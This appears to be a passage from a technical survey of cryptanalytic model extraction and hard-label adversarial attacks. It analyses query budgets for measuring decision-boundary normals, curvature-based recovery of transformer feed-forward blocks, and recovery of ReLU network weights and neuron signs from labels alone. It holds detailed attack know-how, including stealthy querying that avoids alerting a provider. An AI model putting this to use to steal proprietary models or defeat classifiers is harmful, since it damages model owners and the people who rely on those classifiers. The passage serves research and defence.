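When the score is visible, an adaptive user needs 62,800 real-valued queries to measure 80 gradients of this size by finite differences. Algorithm 2 makes the same number of searches, each of which determines 50 binary digits at one query per digit. Hiding the score behind a threshold therefore multiplies the number of queries by 50.

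The budget leaves out the queries needed to find positive inputs and to restart after a shallow crossing. If γ = 0.01, finding the 80 positive inputs takes about 8,000 queries, which is negligible. Each restart could take up to 39,250, though a user can stop a pass as soon as one cᵢ turns out too large.

The 784 tilted searches in a pass are independent, so the user can run them in parallel. A pass then takes 50 rounds to reach the boundary and 50 to find the normal, and 80 passes take 8,000 rounds. If the user omits the projection and measures normals on 80 independent random lines, the user can also process all the lines in parallel, which takes the same number of queries but only about 100 rounds.

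As in the search along a line segment, larger batches reduce the number of rounds further but require more queries in total. With 31 queries per round, for example, each search takes ten rounds.

| Strategy | Rounds | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, 1 query per search and round | 8,000 | 3.14 million |
| No projection, 1 query per search and round | 100 | 3.14 million |
| No projection, 31 queries per search and round | 20 | 19.5 million |
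| No projection, 1,023 queries per search and round | 10 | 321 million |
| No projection, a full grid for each search | 2 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

The projection therefore accounts for nearly all the rounds but saves no queries in this budget. It does guarantee that the normals span all 80 dimensions. Without it, the normals on 80 random lines would have to do so by chance, and by a clear margin. If the normals vary only a thousandth as much in some direction as in the others, an error of 4 × 10⁻⁷ in each normal becomes roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴ in that direction.

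Jayaram and colleagues note that earlier methods for span recovery assumed such a margin and needed more queries as it shrank. A user who omits the projection relies on a similar assumption. In the ReLU experiments by Jayaram and colleagues, which used exact gradients instead of labels, recovery was about equally good with and without the adaptive variant.

### Must the queries be adaptive?

Jayaram and colleagues prove that an adaptive method succeeds, but they prove no lower bound for non-adaptive queries, so a non-adaptive method might also succeed efficiently.

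The linear classifier fills part of this gap. A single neuron that returns 1 when w·x ≥ 1, with a weight vector w of length 1, satisfies all four assumptions, with γ ≈ 0.16. The argument that counted answer patterns for sign(w·x) classifiers works here with minor changes. For n = 784 and an angular error of 10⁻⁶, it gives a lower bound of about 280 million fixed queries. One pass of Algorithm 2 with 50-step searches takes 39,250 queries, and the flat boundary means there is no error from curvature. Any non-adaptive method that handles every network covered by the theorem therefore needs a very large number of queries to reach high precision.

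The counting argument does not show a comparable gap for coarse estimates. It also does not show that a method must use the directions already found to choose later inputs. In the tanh example, choosing them this way makes the algorithm fail.

### Smooth networks that return numbers

Even a perfect version of Algorithm 2 would find only the span of A, not its individual rows. Recent attacks on networks with smooth activations separate the rows using the curvature that Algorithm 2 treats as an error, but they generally need numerical outputs.

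In the tanh network, second derivatives identify the individual rows of A, whereas the gradients alone determine only the plane those rows span. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is diagonal. At the boundary point where the tanh values are 0.8 and 0.2, its diagonal entries are −0.576, −0.384 and 0. The two nonzero entries correspond to the first two input axes, which are the rows of A.

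For a score of the form b₁φ(a₁·x) + … + bₘφ(aₘ·x), the Hessian is

b₁φ″(a₁·x)·a₁a₁ᵀ + … + bₘφ″(aₘ·x)·aₘaₘᵀ.

Each neuron contributes a fixed matrix aⱼaⱼᵀ to the Hessian, and only its coefficient changes with the input or output. If the rows aⱼ are not perpendicular, one Hessian does not identify them. Several Hessians are different weighted sums of the same matrices, so a user can look for the set of matrices that fits them all. The sign of aⱼ remains unknown, because aⱼ and −aⱼ give the same matrix.

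Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, apply this idea to the feed-forward blocks in every transformer layer. Their attacker chooses the input of one block and sees its entire output vector, without rounding in the basic attack. Such access might exist where a service runs parts of a model separately. The attack needs more than labels or the scores that the complete model returns.

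Hasan and Vassilev estimate the Hessian by finite differences, using 2d² + 1 queries for a block with d inputs, or 8,193 queries for d = 64. Every query returns all the output coordinates, so the same queries yield 16 Hessians. On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the recovered directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.919 with the true ones for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. A cosine of 0.919 is an angle of about 23°, so these estimates are much rougher than a boundary normal measured in double precision. They were still accurate enough to fit the remaining weights and build substitutes that agreed with the original classifiers on more than 92% of predictions.

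Rounding the outputs or adding noise to them greatly reduced recovery when the attacker kept the same step size. Once Hasan and Vassilev adapted the step, the average cosine returned to 0.919 with rounding and 0.908 with noise. Choosing the step involves the same kind of tradeoff as the one between κh/2 and p/h.

Many language models use gated blocks, which multiply two linear functions of the input after passing one of them through an activation. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recovers these from numerical outputs as well. The attacker obtains candidate directions from Hessians, then compares the outputs at x and −x. Their difference does not depend on the signs of the candidate directions, but their sum does, so the attacker can determine the magnitudes and then the signs.

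In high-precision arithmetic, the median error of the copied outputs was below 1% on blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, though the Llama test covered only 256 input coordinates. In four lower-precision tests, the median error stayed below 5%, but none of these copies reproduced every stored weight. Shi and Fu stress that nobody yet knows how to derive a block's outputs from the complete model's outputs, so their method is not an attack on a public service.

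Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, attack whole networks. Their method, presented at CRYPTO 2026, covers GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other activations that are nearly linear outside a narrow region. For example, SiLU is almost exactly 0 at −20 and almost exactly 20 at 20. Far from the narrow region, such a network behaves much like a ReLU network, and the attacker can compare the linear zones on either side of the region. The method also uses higher derivatives, which a user can estimate directly only from numerical outputs. It recovers weights and biases and can identify an unknown activation function. According to Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, the method assumes that the attacker knows the architecture.

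The method also needs very precise outputs and may recover only some of the parameters, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They attack services that compute on protected data using integers that wrap around when they become too large. Each wraparound makes the output jump, even if the activation is smooth, and these jumps let them recover all the parameters from much less precise outputs.

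Labels also contain some information about curvature. At a sideways distance of 10⁻⁴, a boundary with κ = 1 departs from its tangent by 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 50 million times the location error of 10⁻¹⁶. A user with double-precision inputs could therefore measure the boundary's curvature and, in principle, search those measurements for individual rows of A. Hasan and Vassilev's method does not do this, since it starts from the block's numerical outputs.

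## Estimating one boundary normal: random batches compared with bisection

Algorithm 2 uses nearly all its queries to measure boundary normals, because each normal takes a separate search along each of n directions. A user who has found one boundary point could instead query a batch of small random changes to that point in a single round and average the changes according to their labels. Each direction takes one query instead of a whole search, but yields only one bit. Which method needs fewer queries depends on how accurate the normal must be and how reliable the labels are.

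### Averaging a random batch

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use this kind of averaging to construct adversarial examples. From a boundary point x, the user draws B random vectors u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and queries the inputs x + δu_b, where δ is small. Writing the labels as φ_b = 1 or −1, the estimate of the normal is

v = (φ₁u₁ + … + φ_B·u_B)/B.

A label of −1 reverses its vector, so every term in the sum points towards the side labelled 1. The components along the normal therefore add up, while those perpendicular to it largely cancel.

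The accuracy of v is easy to work out when the boundary is flat. We can replace the random unit vectors with Gaussian vectors, which have the same distribution of directions and, in many dimensions, nearly equal lengths.

1. Each term's part along the normal is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian number, which averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.
2. In each of the n − 1 sideways directions, the terms have mean 0 and variance 1, so their average has variance 1/B. The total sideways part of v has a length of about √(n/B).
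3. The tangent of the angle between v and the normal is the ratio of these lengths, √(πn/(2B)).

It follows that

cosine = 1/√(1 + πn/(2B)).

For n = 784, a batch of 784 random queries gives an estimate whose cosine with the true normal is 0.62. Reaching a cosine of 0.99, or an angle of 8°, takes about 61,000 queries. Each tenfold reduction in the angle requires a hundred times as many queries, so an angle of 10⁻⁶ radians takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵.

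The formula assumes that x lies exactly on the boundary. A random change of length δ moves a 784-pixel input only about δ/28 along the normal. If x is twice that far from the boundary, about 98% of the labels are the same and most of the batch is wasted. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright therefore match δ to the precision of the binary search that found x. They also subtract the average label from each label, which reduces the random error when one label is much more common. They prove that, on a curved boundary, the bias of the estimate disappears as δ approaches zero.

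*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) defines a similar estimator for linear classifiers whose boundary does not have to pass through the origin. The estimator's average approximates the normal if the user has a good estimate of the offset.

### Bisecting along every direction

*Normal Alignment* (2026), a paper on weight extraction, describes how to find the normal by line searches. The user moves a distance α from the boundary point along one coordinate, then searches along a fixed reference coordinate for the distance β that brings the input back to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the two moves change the score by equal and opposite amounts, so −β/α is the ratio of the normal's entry for the first coordinate to its entry for the reference coordinate. Repeating this for every other coordinate gives the whole normal, up to scale.

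The reference can be any direction that crosses the boundary, but one close to the normal works best. For n = 784, averaging 1,232 random queries gives a direction about 45° from the normal. The user then needs one ratio for each of the 783 directions perpendicular to the reference, and each ratio lies between about −1 and 1. After m bisection steps per ratio, each is accurate to within 2⁻ᵐ, so the total error is at most √783·2⁻ᵐ, or about 28·2⁻ᵐ.

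Eight steps reduce this to 0.11, which guarantees a cosine of at least 0.99. The total is 1,232 + 783 × 8 = 7,496 queries. A reference direction estimated from only 100 queries is about 74° from the normal. The ratios can then be up to four times as large, so each search needs two more steps, and the total is 100 + 783 × 10 = 7,930 queries.

| Angle in radians | Random batch | Bisection, including 1,232 queries for the reference |
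|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (cosine 0.99) | 61,000 | 7,496 |
| 0.01 | 12.3 million | 10,628 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 123 billion | 16,109 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 20,807 |

If the searches run in parallel, even the last row takes only 26 rounds, one for the batch and 25 for the bisection. For angles above about 25°, the random batch needs fewer queries than this guarantee.

### Getting more from fixed queries

Averaging is not the best use of a fixed batch. A simple improvement is to make the random directions perpendicular to one another. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, prove that with q such directions the mean squared cosine is

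(2(q − 1)/π + 1)/n.

For q = n = 784, orthogonal directions give a cosine of about 0.80, compared with 0.62 for the same number of independent directions. Averaging several orthogonal sets, each rotated at random, gives a cosine of 0.99 after about 22,000 queries, instead of 61,000 with independent directions. Reducing the angular error tenfold still takes a hundred times as many queries.

Searching for a direction consistent with every label gives a larger improvement. With 1,000 random queries in two dimensions, averaging has a typical error of 0.04 radians, while the arc of directions consistent with all 1,000 labels is about 0.006 radians wide. Jacques and colleagues note that the error of a consistent direction can fall almost in proportion to 1/B, instead of 1/√B. For an angle of 10⁻⁶, the counting bound is 288 million fixed queries, which is far below 10¹⁵ but still about 14,000 times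 the number that bisection needs.

Averaging tolerates errors. A single wrong label or a slightly curved boundary may leave no direction consistent with all the answers, but it hardly changes the average of a large batch.

### How accurate a normal needs to be

Adversarial attacks can use very rough normals. HopSkipJump starts with a misclassified image and repeatedly moves it closer to the original:

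1. Bisect between the current image and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Estimate the normal from a batch of random queries. The first batch has 100, and the t-th has 100·√t.
3. Step along the estimated normal into the misclassified region, halving the step until the image is misclassified there.

The queries within a batch do not depend on one another, but the location of each batch depends on earlier answers. A budget of 25,000 queries allows about 50 batches.

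A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 input values. For this size, the formula gives a cosine of only 0.02 for the first batch, or an angle of almost 89°. The estimate's component along the normal is still about ten times as large as that of a typical random direction, and the estimate almost always points to the correct side.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured the median distance between original and misclassified ImageNet photographs. With their attack, it was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. With Boundary Attack, which walks randomly along the boundary, it was 36.86, 31.95 and 2.71 after the same numbers of queries.

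Prior-OPT, an attack by Ma and colleagues, combines one-query comparisons with bisection to look for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. In each iteration, it tests a batch of random directions with one query each and combines the answers into one vector. It then uses binary searches to set the weights of this vector and the gradients of other models that the attacker owns. The searches depend on the batch, and each batch depends on the previous iteration.

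On a vision transformer, Prior-OPT with two such models reached a mean distance of 3.61 after 10,000 queries, compared with 5.64 for HopSkipJump. Part of this improvement comes from the attacker's own models, since the attacker can compute their gradients without querying the target.

Other recent attacks try to make better use of rough estimates or avoid them. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds momentum, which can speed up the search even if the gradient estimates are no better. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that estimating normals typically takes many queries and describes a line of attacks that don't estimate them.

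One label may also be worse to receive than the other, for example if it can alert the provider. A random batch on the boundary returns both about equally often. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), Stealthy HSJA, an earlier attack designed to avoid the worse label, sends about 10 million queries for every 1,000 that return it.

Weight extraction needs much more accurate normals, because it computes a neuron's weights from the change in the normal where the boundary bends. Ito and colleagues therefore use bisection. As in Algorithm 2, they compute the normal from the reciprocals of the distances to the boundary, here measured along the 784 coordinates. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same three authors, gives the same procedure.

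In their 2026 experiments, Ito and colleagues collected 20,000 points at such bends using about 5.3 billion queries, or 266,000 per point. Each point requires at least two normals, so one normal took at most about 133,000 queries on average, including the queries used to find the bends. The weight vectors they recovered for the hidden layers were accurate to within 10⁻⁵. Measuring even one normal that accurately by averaging a random batch would take about 1.2 × 10¹³ queries.

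### Labels that are wrong at random

Suppose each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The wrong labels multiply the average part of v along the normal by 1 − 2p but leave the size of the sideways part unchanged. A random batch therefore needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many queries, which is 1.6 times as many for p = 0.1 and 25 times for p = 0.4.

Ordinary bisection is more fragile, because one wrong answer makes it discard the half that contains the boundary. With p = 0.1, a 25-step search has about a 7% chance of receiving only correct answers. The user can repeat each query and take a majority vote. For the 783 searches in the last row of the table, 23 repetitions per step give about a 99% chance that every vote is correct, but they raise the total from 19,575 queries to about 450,000.

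Probabilistic bisection uses the answers more efficiently. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, describe the method, which goes back to Horstein:

1. Start with a uniform probability distribution for the boundary's position on the segment.
2. Query the median of the distribution.
3. Multiply the probabilities on the side indicated by the answer by 2(1 − p) and those on the other side by 2p.
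4. Repeat from step 2, and return the final median.

A wrong answer only lowers the probability of the true position, and later answers can raise it again. Castro and Nowak quote an error bound for a version by Burnashev and Zigangirov, which restricts the queries to a grid. By this bound, 129 queries per search, or about 101,000 in all, are enough for the same task with 99% confidence.

The theoretical minimum is lower still. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) gives the number of queries for a search among N positions as roughly log₂N/(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). For p = 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many as without noise. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) adds a term for the required confidence. The two terms add up to about 60 queries per search here, or 47,000 in all. The number still grows with the logarithm of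 the precision, so bisection keeps its exponential advantage over fixed queries when errors are independent.

These methods assume that repeating a query gives a new, independent answer, as *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) states explicitly. If a deterministic service mislabels an input, it returns the same wrong label every time. The user can instead query slightly different inputs, which works if errors at neighbouring inputs are independent but not if those inputs share their errors.

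A service may round every pixel to one of 256 levels before classifying the image. Inputs that round to the same levels then get the same label, so bisection along one pixel of range 1 cannot locate the boundary more precisely than about 1/255, and steps after the eighth add no precision. A random batch that changes many pixels by several levels each is less affected, because the rounding errors largely average out.

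### Errors that become more common near the boundary

Bisection sends most of its queries close to the boundary, so it is especially sensitive to less reliable labels there. In Castro and Nowak's model, the probability of the label 1 at distance s from the boundary differs from one half by an amount of order s^(κ−1), where κ ≥ 1. If κ = 1, labels stay more reliable than a coin toss right up to the boundary, as in the examples with a constant p. If κ > 1, they become almost random as s approaches zero.

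The exponential gain from adaptive queries requires κ = 1. For κ > 1, Castro and Nowak prove that the excess classification error, meaning the error above that of the best classifier, can fall no faster than

n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) with adaptive queries and n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) with fixed ones,

where n is now the number of labels. At κ = 2, these rates are 1/n and 1/n^(2/3). The excess error is proportional to the κ-th power of the error in the boundary's position, so the rates also show how many queries it takes to locate the boundary. The table gives the number for a precision of 1/1000 on a segment of length 1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

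| κ | Adaptive queries | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 3 | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |

For κ = 2, the fixed count is only the adaptive count raised to the power 1.5. As κ grows, this power approaches 1. Even so, Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, prove that under a closely related noise model, adaptive queries always need asymptotically fewer labels than non-adaptive ones for any family of classifiers with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way.

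Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice, because small errors in the inputs make the label probability change gradually across the boundary. A service could cause the same gradual change by adding random noise to each input before classifying it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise along the normal. Bisection works almost as usual until the interval is about σ wide. From there, locating the boundary to within σ/1000 takes about 1.6 million queries, compared with ten without noise.

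The effect on estimating a normal in n dimensions is easy to calculate for a flat boundary. Suppose that all the random changes have length h and that the line searches also start at a sideways distance of h, with a reference direction close to the normal. Once the searches have reached the scale of σ, the squared tangent of the error angle after B queries is about

(πn/(2B))·(1 + nσ²/h²) for the random batch and (πn/(2B))·(nσ²/h²) for the searches.

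Noise therefore reduces bisection's exponential advantage to a constant factor. The random batch needs 1 + h²/(nσ²) times as many queries as the searches, whatever the required accuracy. If a typical random change moves the input 10σ along the normal, the factor is 101. If it moves the input by only σ, the factor is 2, and with even more noise the two methods need almost the same number of queries.

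Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran into this problem when they attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that returns the majority label of random points around each input. The binary search became unstable near the boundary, so they made it stop earlier. HopSkipJump then converged only slightly more slowly than on ordinary models. With 2,000 queries per image, it found a misclassified image within a distance of 3 in 93% of cases.

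*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts the number of queries to the noise level, so it needs about as many as HopSkipJump when there is little noise. Randomised defences offered almost no additional protection against it. This fits the calculation for random batches, which need only moderately more queries unless the noise is large compared with the test changes. Weight extraction needs far more accurate normals, so it may not work under the same noise.

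Mapping an entire smooth boundary is much harder than measuring one normal, even with perfect labels. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) summarises Castro's strategy, which divides all but one of the input coordinates into cells, runs one line search in each cell and extrapolates from the results. The number of cells, and therefore of searches, grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

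For 784 inputs and a boundary with bounded curvature, Castro and Nowak's rates imply that halving the error multiplies the number of labels by about 2³⁹¹·⁵ with adaptive queries and 2³⁹²·⁵ with fixed ones. Both factors are impossibly large, and one is only twice the other. These rates apply to arbitrary smooth boundaries, but a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces determined by a limited number of weights. Recovering those weights removes the need to map every piece separately.

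## Recovering the weights of a ReLU network from labels alone

Theorem 4.3 does not cover ReLU networks, although their decision boundaries are simpler than those of smooth networks. Each decision boundary consists of flat pieces and bends only where it meets an activation boundary. An input on both boundaries is an intersection point, and a user can find such points without scores by following the decision boundary.

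A network with four inputs and three neurons shows how much a bend reveals. Its score is

max(x₁ + x₄, 0) + max(x₂ + x₃, 0) + max(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, 0),

and the threshold is 1. At the input (1, 1.5, −3, 0), only the first neuron is active and the score is exactly 1. The boundary normal there is (1, 0, 0, 1), so the user can reduce x₂ without leaving the boundary. This works until x₂ = 1, where the third neuron switches on. At x₂ = 0.9 the score is already 1.2, because the boundary has bent away. Beyond the bend, the normal is

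(1, 0, 0, 1) + (1, −2, 0, 0) = (2, −2, 0, 1),

and the added vector consists of the third neuron's weights.

### From four neurons to 832

A block cipher encrypts data by alternating secret linear steps with publicly known nonlinear ones. A ReLU network of known architecture has the same structure, with the weights in place of the key, and this similarity drew cryptographers to the problem.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues published the first label-only attack that in theory recovers a whole ReLU network. It measures normals in different regions of the input space and combines them into weights. For a network with n neurons, the attack can recover all the parameters from n + 1 special activation patterns. The normals alone do not show which side of its activation boundary each neuron is active on, so the attack tries the possible combinations of sides. Chen and colleagues estimate that this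 takes about n·2^(n²+n+k) steps for k hidden layers. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and 10²³ for eight. The attack works only on networks that compute a single score.

Their estimate of the number of queries also contains a factor of 2ⁿ. Carlini and colleagues describe that number as polynomial, but only for some of the parameters and for certain architectures.

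Carlini and colleagues presented an attack at Eurocrypt 2025 that works with any number of classes and, according to their analysis, needs polynomial time and a polynomial number of queries. They applied it to a CIFAR10 network with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons across four hidden layers. Trying every combination of signs for one of its 256-neuron layers would have taken 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

However, this demonstration used information that an outsider does not have. Ito and colleagues point out that the program computed the normals from the network's weights and used the network's internal states to detect when a neuron switched. The experiment therefore tested whether error-free measurements determine the weights, not whether label queries can supply accurate enough measurements.

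### Following the boundary to a bend

To collect one intersection point, the user proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random inputs until two have different labels, and bisect between them to find a boundary point.
2. Take a small random step from that point and bisect again, which gives a second boundary point nearby. The line through the two points runs roughly along the boundary.
3. Measure the normal at the first point by bisection, and use it to correct the direction so that it runs exactly along the flat piece.
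4. Move in this direction until the boundary bends away. As long as two inputs slightly to either side of the expected boundary have different labels, the boundary is still there.
5. Find the boundary again just beyond the bend, and measure its normal there.

The result is an intersection point and two normals. The flat pieces on either side of the bend meet in the intersection space, which has two fewer dimensions than the input space. Every direction within it is perpendicular to both normals.

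The attack assumes that the service accepts inputs of any size and computes with high precision. An error in the estimated normal can make a straight path drift off the boundary, which looks like a bend. Large steps along the boundary can skip over a bend, but small steps need more queries.

### Grouping the points and solving for the weights

The two normals at an intersection point differ by a multiple of the switching neuron's weight vector, but their lengths are unknown, so the user can't subtract one from the other. A single point shows only that the weight vector lies in the plane the two normals span. Another point where the same neuron switches, but with different neurons active, gives a second plane containing the weight vector.

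In the example, the third neuron also switches at (1, 1, 0, −3), where the second neuron is active and the first is not. The normals there are (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1, 0). Every linear combination of these two has a fourth entry of zero, and every linear combination of the two normals at the earlier point has a third entry of zero. The only vectors that are combinations of both pairs are the multiples of (1, −2, 0, 0), which is the third neuron's weight vector. The neuron's sum is zero at (1, 1, 0, −3), so 1 − 2 + b = 0 and its bias b is 1.

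Cryptographers call such a vector the neuron's signature. It equals the weight vector up to a nonzero factor, of which only the sign matters.

The user does not know in advance which points belong to the same neuron. In many dimensions, two planes through the origin usually meet only at the origin. The four normals from two points therefore usually have rank 4 when the points belong to different neurons, and they have rank 3 when the points belong to the same neuron. Testing every pair of points this way groups them by neuron.

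A million points form about 500 billion pairs. For every pair, Carlini and colleagues computed the rank of a large set of vectors, and they left the running time of this test out of their demonstration. The 2026 algebraic attack by Chen and colleagues uses a faster test on only the four normals. A second version of the attack computes an approximate signature for each point and groups points whose signatures are nearly parallel. For 2,000 points, this reduced the time from about 847 hours to one minute.

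Chen and colleagues applied these faster tests, using only labels, to a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They recovered the signatures of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third. They also recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. In a convolutional layer, many neurons share the same weights, so the user can combine points from different neurons.

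### Deeper layers

The activation boundary of a deeper neuron is bent in the input space, because earlier neurons switch along it, but flat in the space of the preceding layer's outputs. Once the user has recovered the earlier layers, they can compute these outputs for any input without further queries, as well as the matrix Γ that describes how the outputs change when the input moves slightly. Multiplying the directions in an intersection space by Γ gives the corresponding changes in the preceding layer's outputs, and the neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to all of these changes.

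A neuron in the preceding layer outputs zero when it is inactive, so a point where this happens contains no information about the next neuron's weight on it. Suppose the next neuron has weights (2, −1, 3). At a point where the third preceding neuron is inactive, we can recover only the ratio 2 : −1. At another point, where the second is inactive, we can recover the ratio 2 : 3, and the two ratios determine the signature.

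If each of 256 preceding neurons were active at half of the points, independently of the others, 15 points would reveal every weight with probability above 99%. But in trained networks, the activity of neurons in neighbouring layers is often strongly related, and some weights rarely or never show up.

### Which steps need adaptive queries

| Step | New queries |
|---|---|
| Find inputs with different labels | Yes, can be fixed in advance |
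| Find the boundary and follow it to a bend | Yes, adaptive |
| Measure the normals on both sides | Yes, adaptive |
| Group the points by neuron | None |
| Solve for the signatures | None |
| Settle the signs by walking along the boundary | Yes, adaptive |
| Settle the signs with the cosine method | None |
| Look for missing weights and check doubtful signatures | Yes, adaptive, using the layers already recovered |

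The first three steps use no recovered weights, so the user can collect points for all the layers before solving for the first one. If each search takes 50 steps, an intersection point needs about 300 rounds: 50 for each of the two boundary points, the first normal, the position of the bend, the boundary beyond it and the second normal. The searches for different points can run in parallel, so collecting a million points takes no more rounds than collecting one.

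Queries that use recovered weights made up less than 0.2% of the total in Ito and colleagues' four 2026 extractions. Nearly all the adaptivity in weight extraction is therefore the same as in finding boundary normals.

### Settling the signs by walking

A neuron's signature shows where it switches but not on which side it is active. The user needs the correct sign, which identifies the active side, before recovering the next layer.

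Carlini and colleagues determine the sign by measuring distances along the decision boundary. From an intersection point, the user walks away from the bend on each side, staying on the boundary, until a neuron in a later layer switches and causes another bend. The target neuron's output changes during the walk on the active side, which affects the inputs of later neurons, but stays at zero on the inactive side. Later neurons therefore tend to switch sooner on the active side, so the side with the shorter distance gets one vote for being active.

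The vote can be wrong because the walk also changes the outputs of other neurons in the target's layer. Neurons in earlier layers may also switch during the walk. The user can recognise the resulting bends from the weights already recovered, but must then measure a new normal before continuing. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the first layer needs about 100 intersection points per neuron and later layers about 1,000. These figures come from experiments with error-free normals, so an outsider might need more points.

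A later version of their paper includes an extraction that uses only labels. Ito and colleagues argue that the network it targets makes the signs unusually easy to find. This network has 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Instead of training it, its designers made the weight vectors in each hidden layer perpendicular to one another and set the biases so that every hidden neuron is active for about half of the sampled inputs. The attack looks for intersection points at which all the earlier neurons are active, which are generally hard to find in trained networks. From such a point, a walk on the inactive side does not change the later layers until an earlier neuron switches, so a bend caused by a later neuron before that switch shows that the walk is on the active side.

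### The cosine method

Ito and colleagues' alternative of September 2026 compares the signature with the two normals that the user has already measured. Write w for the target's weight vector, translated into the input space. The normals on the inactive and active sides, suitably scaled, satisfy

v_on = v_off + βw,

where β describes how strongly the neuron affects the score at that point. It may be positive or negative. Because only v_on contains this extra multiple of w, its cosine with the signature tends to be further from zero. Reversing the signature changes the signs of both cosines but not their sizes, so the comparison works without knowing the sign.

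In the example, the cosines at the first intersection point are 0.32 on the inactive side and 0.89 on the active side. At the other point, they are −0.63 and 0.77. The third neuron is therefore active on the side where x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 is positive, and the weight vector with the correct sign is (1, −2, 0, 0).

The difference is less clear in a large layer, where many other neurons contribute to both normals. Ito and colleagues model the cosines as random numbers with mean zero. For a layer of d neurons with about half of them active, their variance is about 2/d on the inactive side and 6/d on the active side. With d = 128, the standard deviations are about 0.125 and 0.22, and a single comparison would pick the wrong side about a third of the time.

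The user therefore averages the difference between the squared cosines over N points. Under the model, this difference has a mean of 4/d and a standard deviation of √80/d. Its average is three standard errors from zero when

√N·4/√80 ≥ 3,

or N ≥ 45. The width d cancels, so a wider layer does not need more points per neuron.

These variances apply after two corrections. First, the user translates the normals into the target layer's own inputs, because the earlier layers stretch some directions more than others. Second, the user reduces the influence of directions in which the other neurons' signatures are concentrated, because training can make many weight vectors point in similar directions, which produces large cosines even on the inactive side. This second correction uses the sum of wⱼwⱼᵀ over the other neurons, which is the same for wⱼ and −wⱼ. Without the corrections, the cosines fitted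 the model well in the second layer of a random network but poorly in deeper layers, and the method did not work well on trained networks.

Ito and colleagues compared the two methods on an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Both methods used the same 50 intersection points per neuron.

| Hidden layer | Neurons tested | Correct with cosines | Of these, with high confidence | Correct with walking |
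|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 119 | 105 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 110 | 85 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 120 | 80 |
| 5 | 126 | 123 | 107 | 67 |
| Total | 510 | 506 | 456 | 337 |

Guessing would give about 255 correct signs. The walking method did better than that overall, but in the fifth layer it was right for only 67 of 126 neurons. It produced no high-confidence results, and the other method made no high-confidence errors. Carlini and colleagues estimate that walking needs more than 50 points, so the comparison does not show how accurate it would be with 1,000. Both methods received error-free points and signatures, and the walking program had access to the network's internal states.

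A further test can determine a neuron's sign from a single point. The normal on the inactive side is a combination of the other active neurons' weight vectors, so it lies in the span of the other neurons' signatures. In a first layer with 128 neurons and 784 inputs, the other 127 signatures cannot span the whole input space, and the normal on the active side lies outside their span unless w happens to lie in it. The user can therefore determine every sign in the first layer.

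In deeper layers, this works only after the user knows most of the signs and can leave out the neurons that are inactive at a given point. Ito and colleagues used it to correct the four remaining errors in the experiment.

### Neurons that almost never switch

All these methods need points at which the target neuron switches between active and inactive. A persistent neuron, which is active for every or nearly every input, may never provide such a point. Leaving out a dead neuron, which is almost always inactive, has little effect because its output is almost always zero, but a persistent neuron contributes to the next layer all the time.

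In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo dispute the polynomial-time claim. Their evidence comes from networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer, which they trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They sent random Gaussian inputs through each network and recorded how often each neuron was active. The frequency with which a layer's least often active neuron was active fell roughly exponentially with depth, as did the frequency with which its least often inactive neuron was inactive.

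They also found that a neuron's share of the intersection points was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is active. This is the chance that the neuron is active for exactly one of two random inputs. It is 0.5 when p is one half. A neuron that is inactive for one input in a million has a value of about two in a million, so it should produce intersection points about 250,000 times less often.

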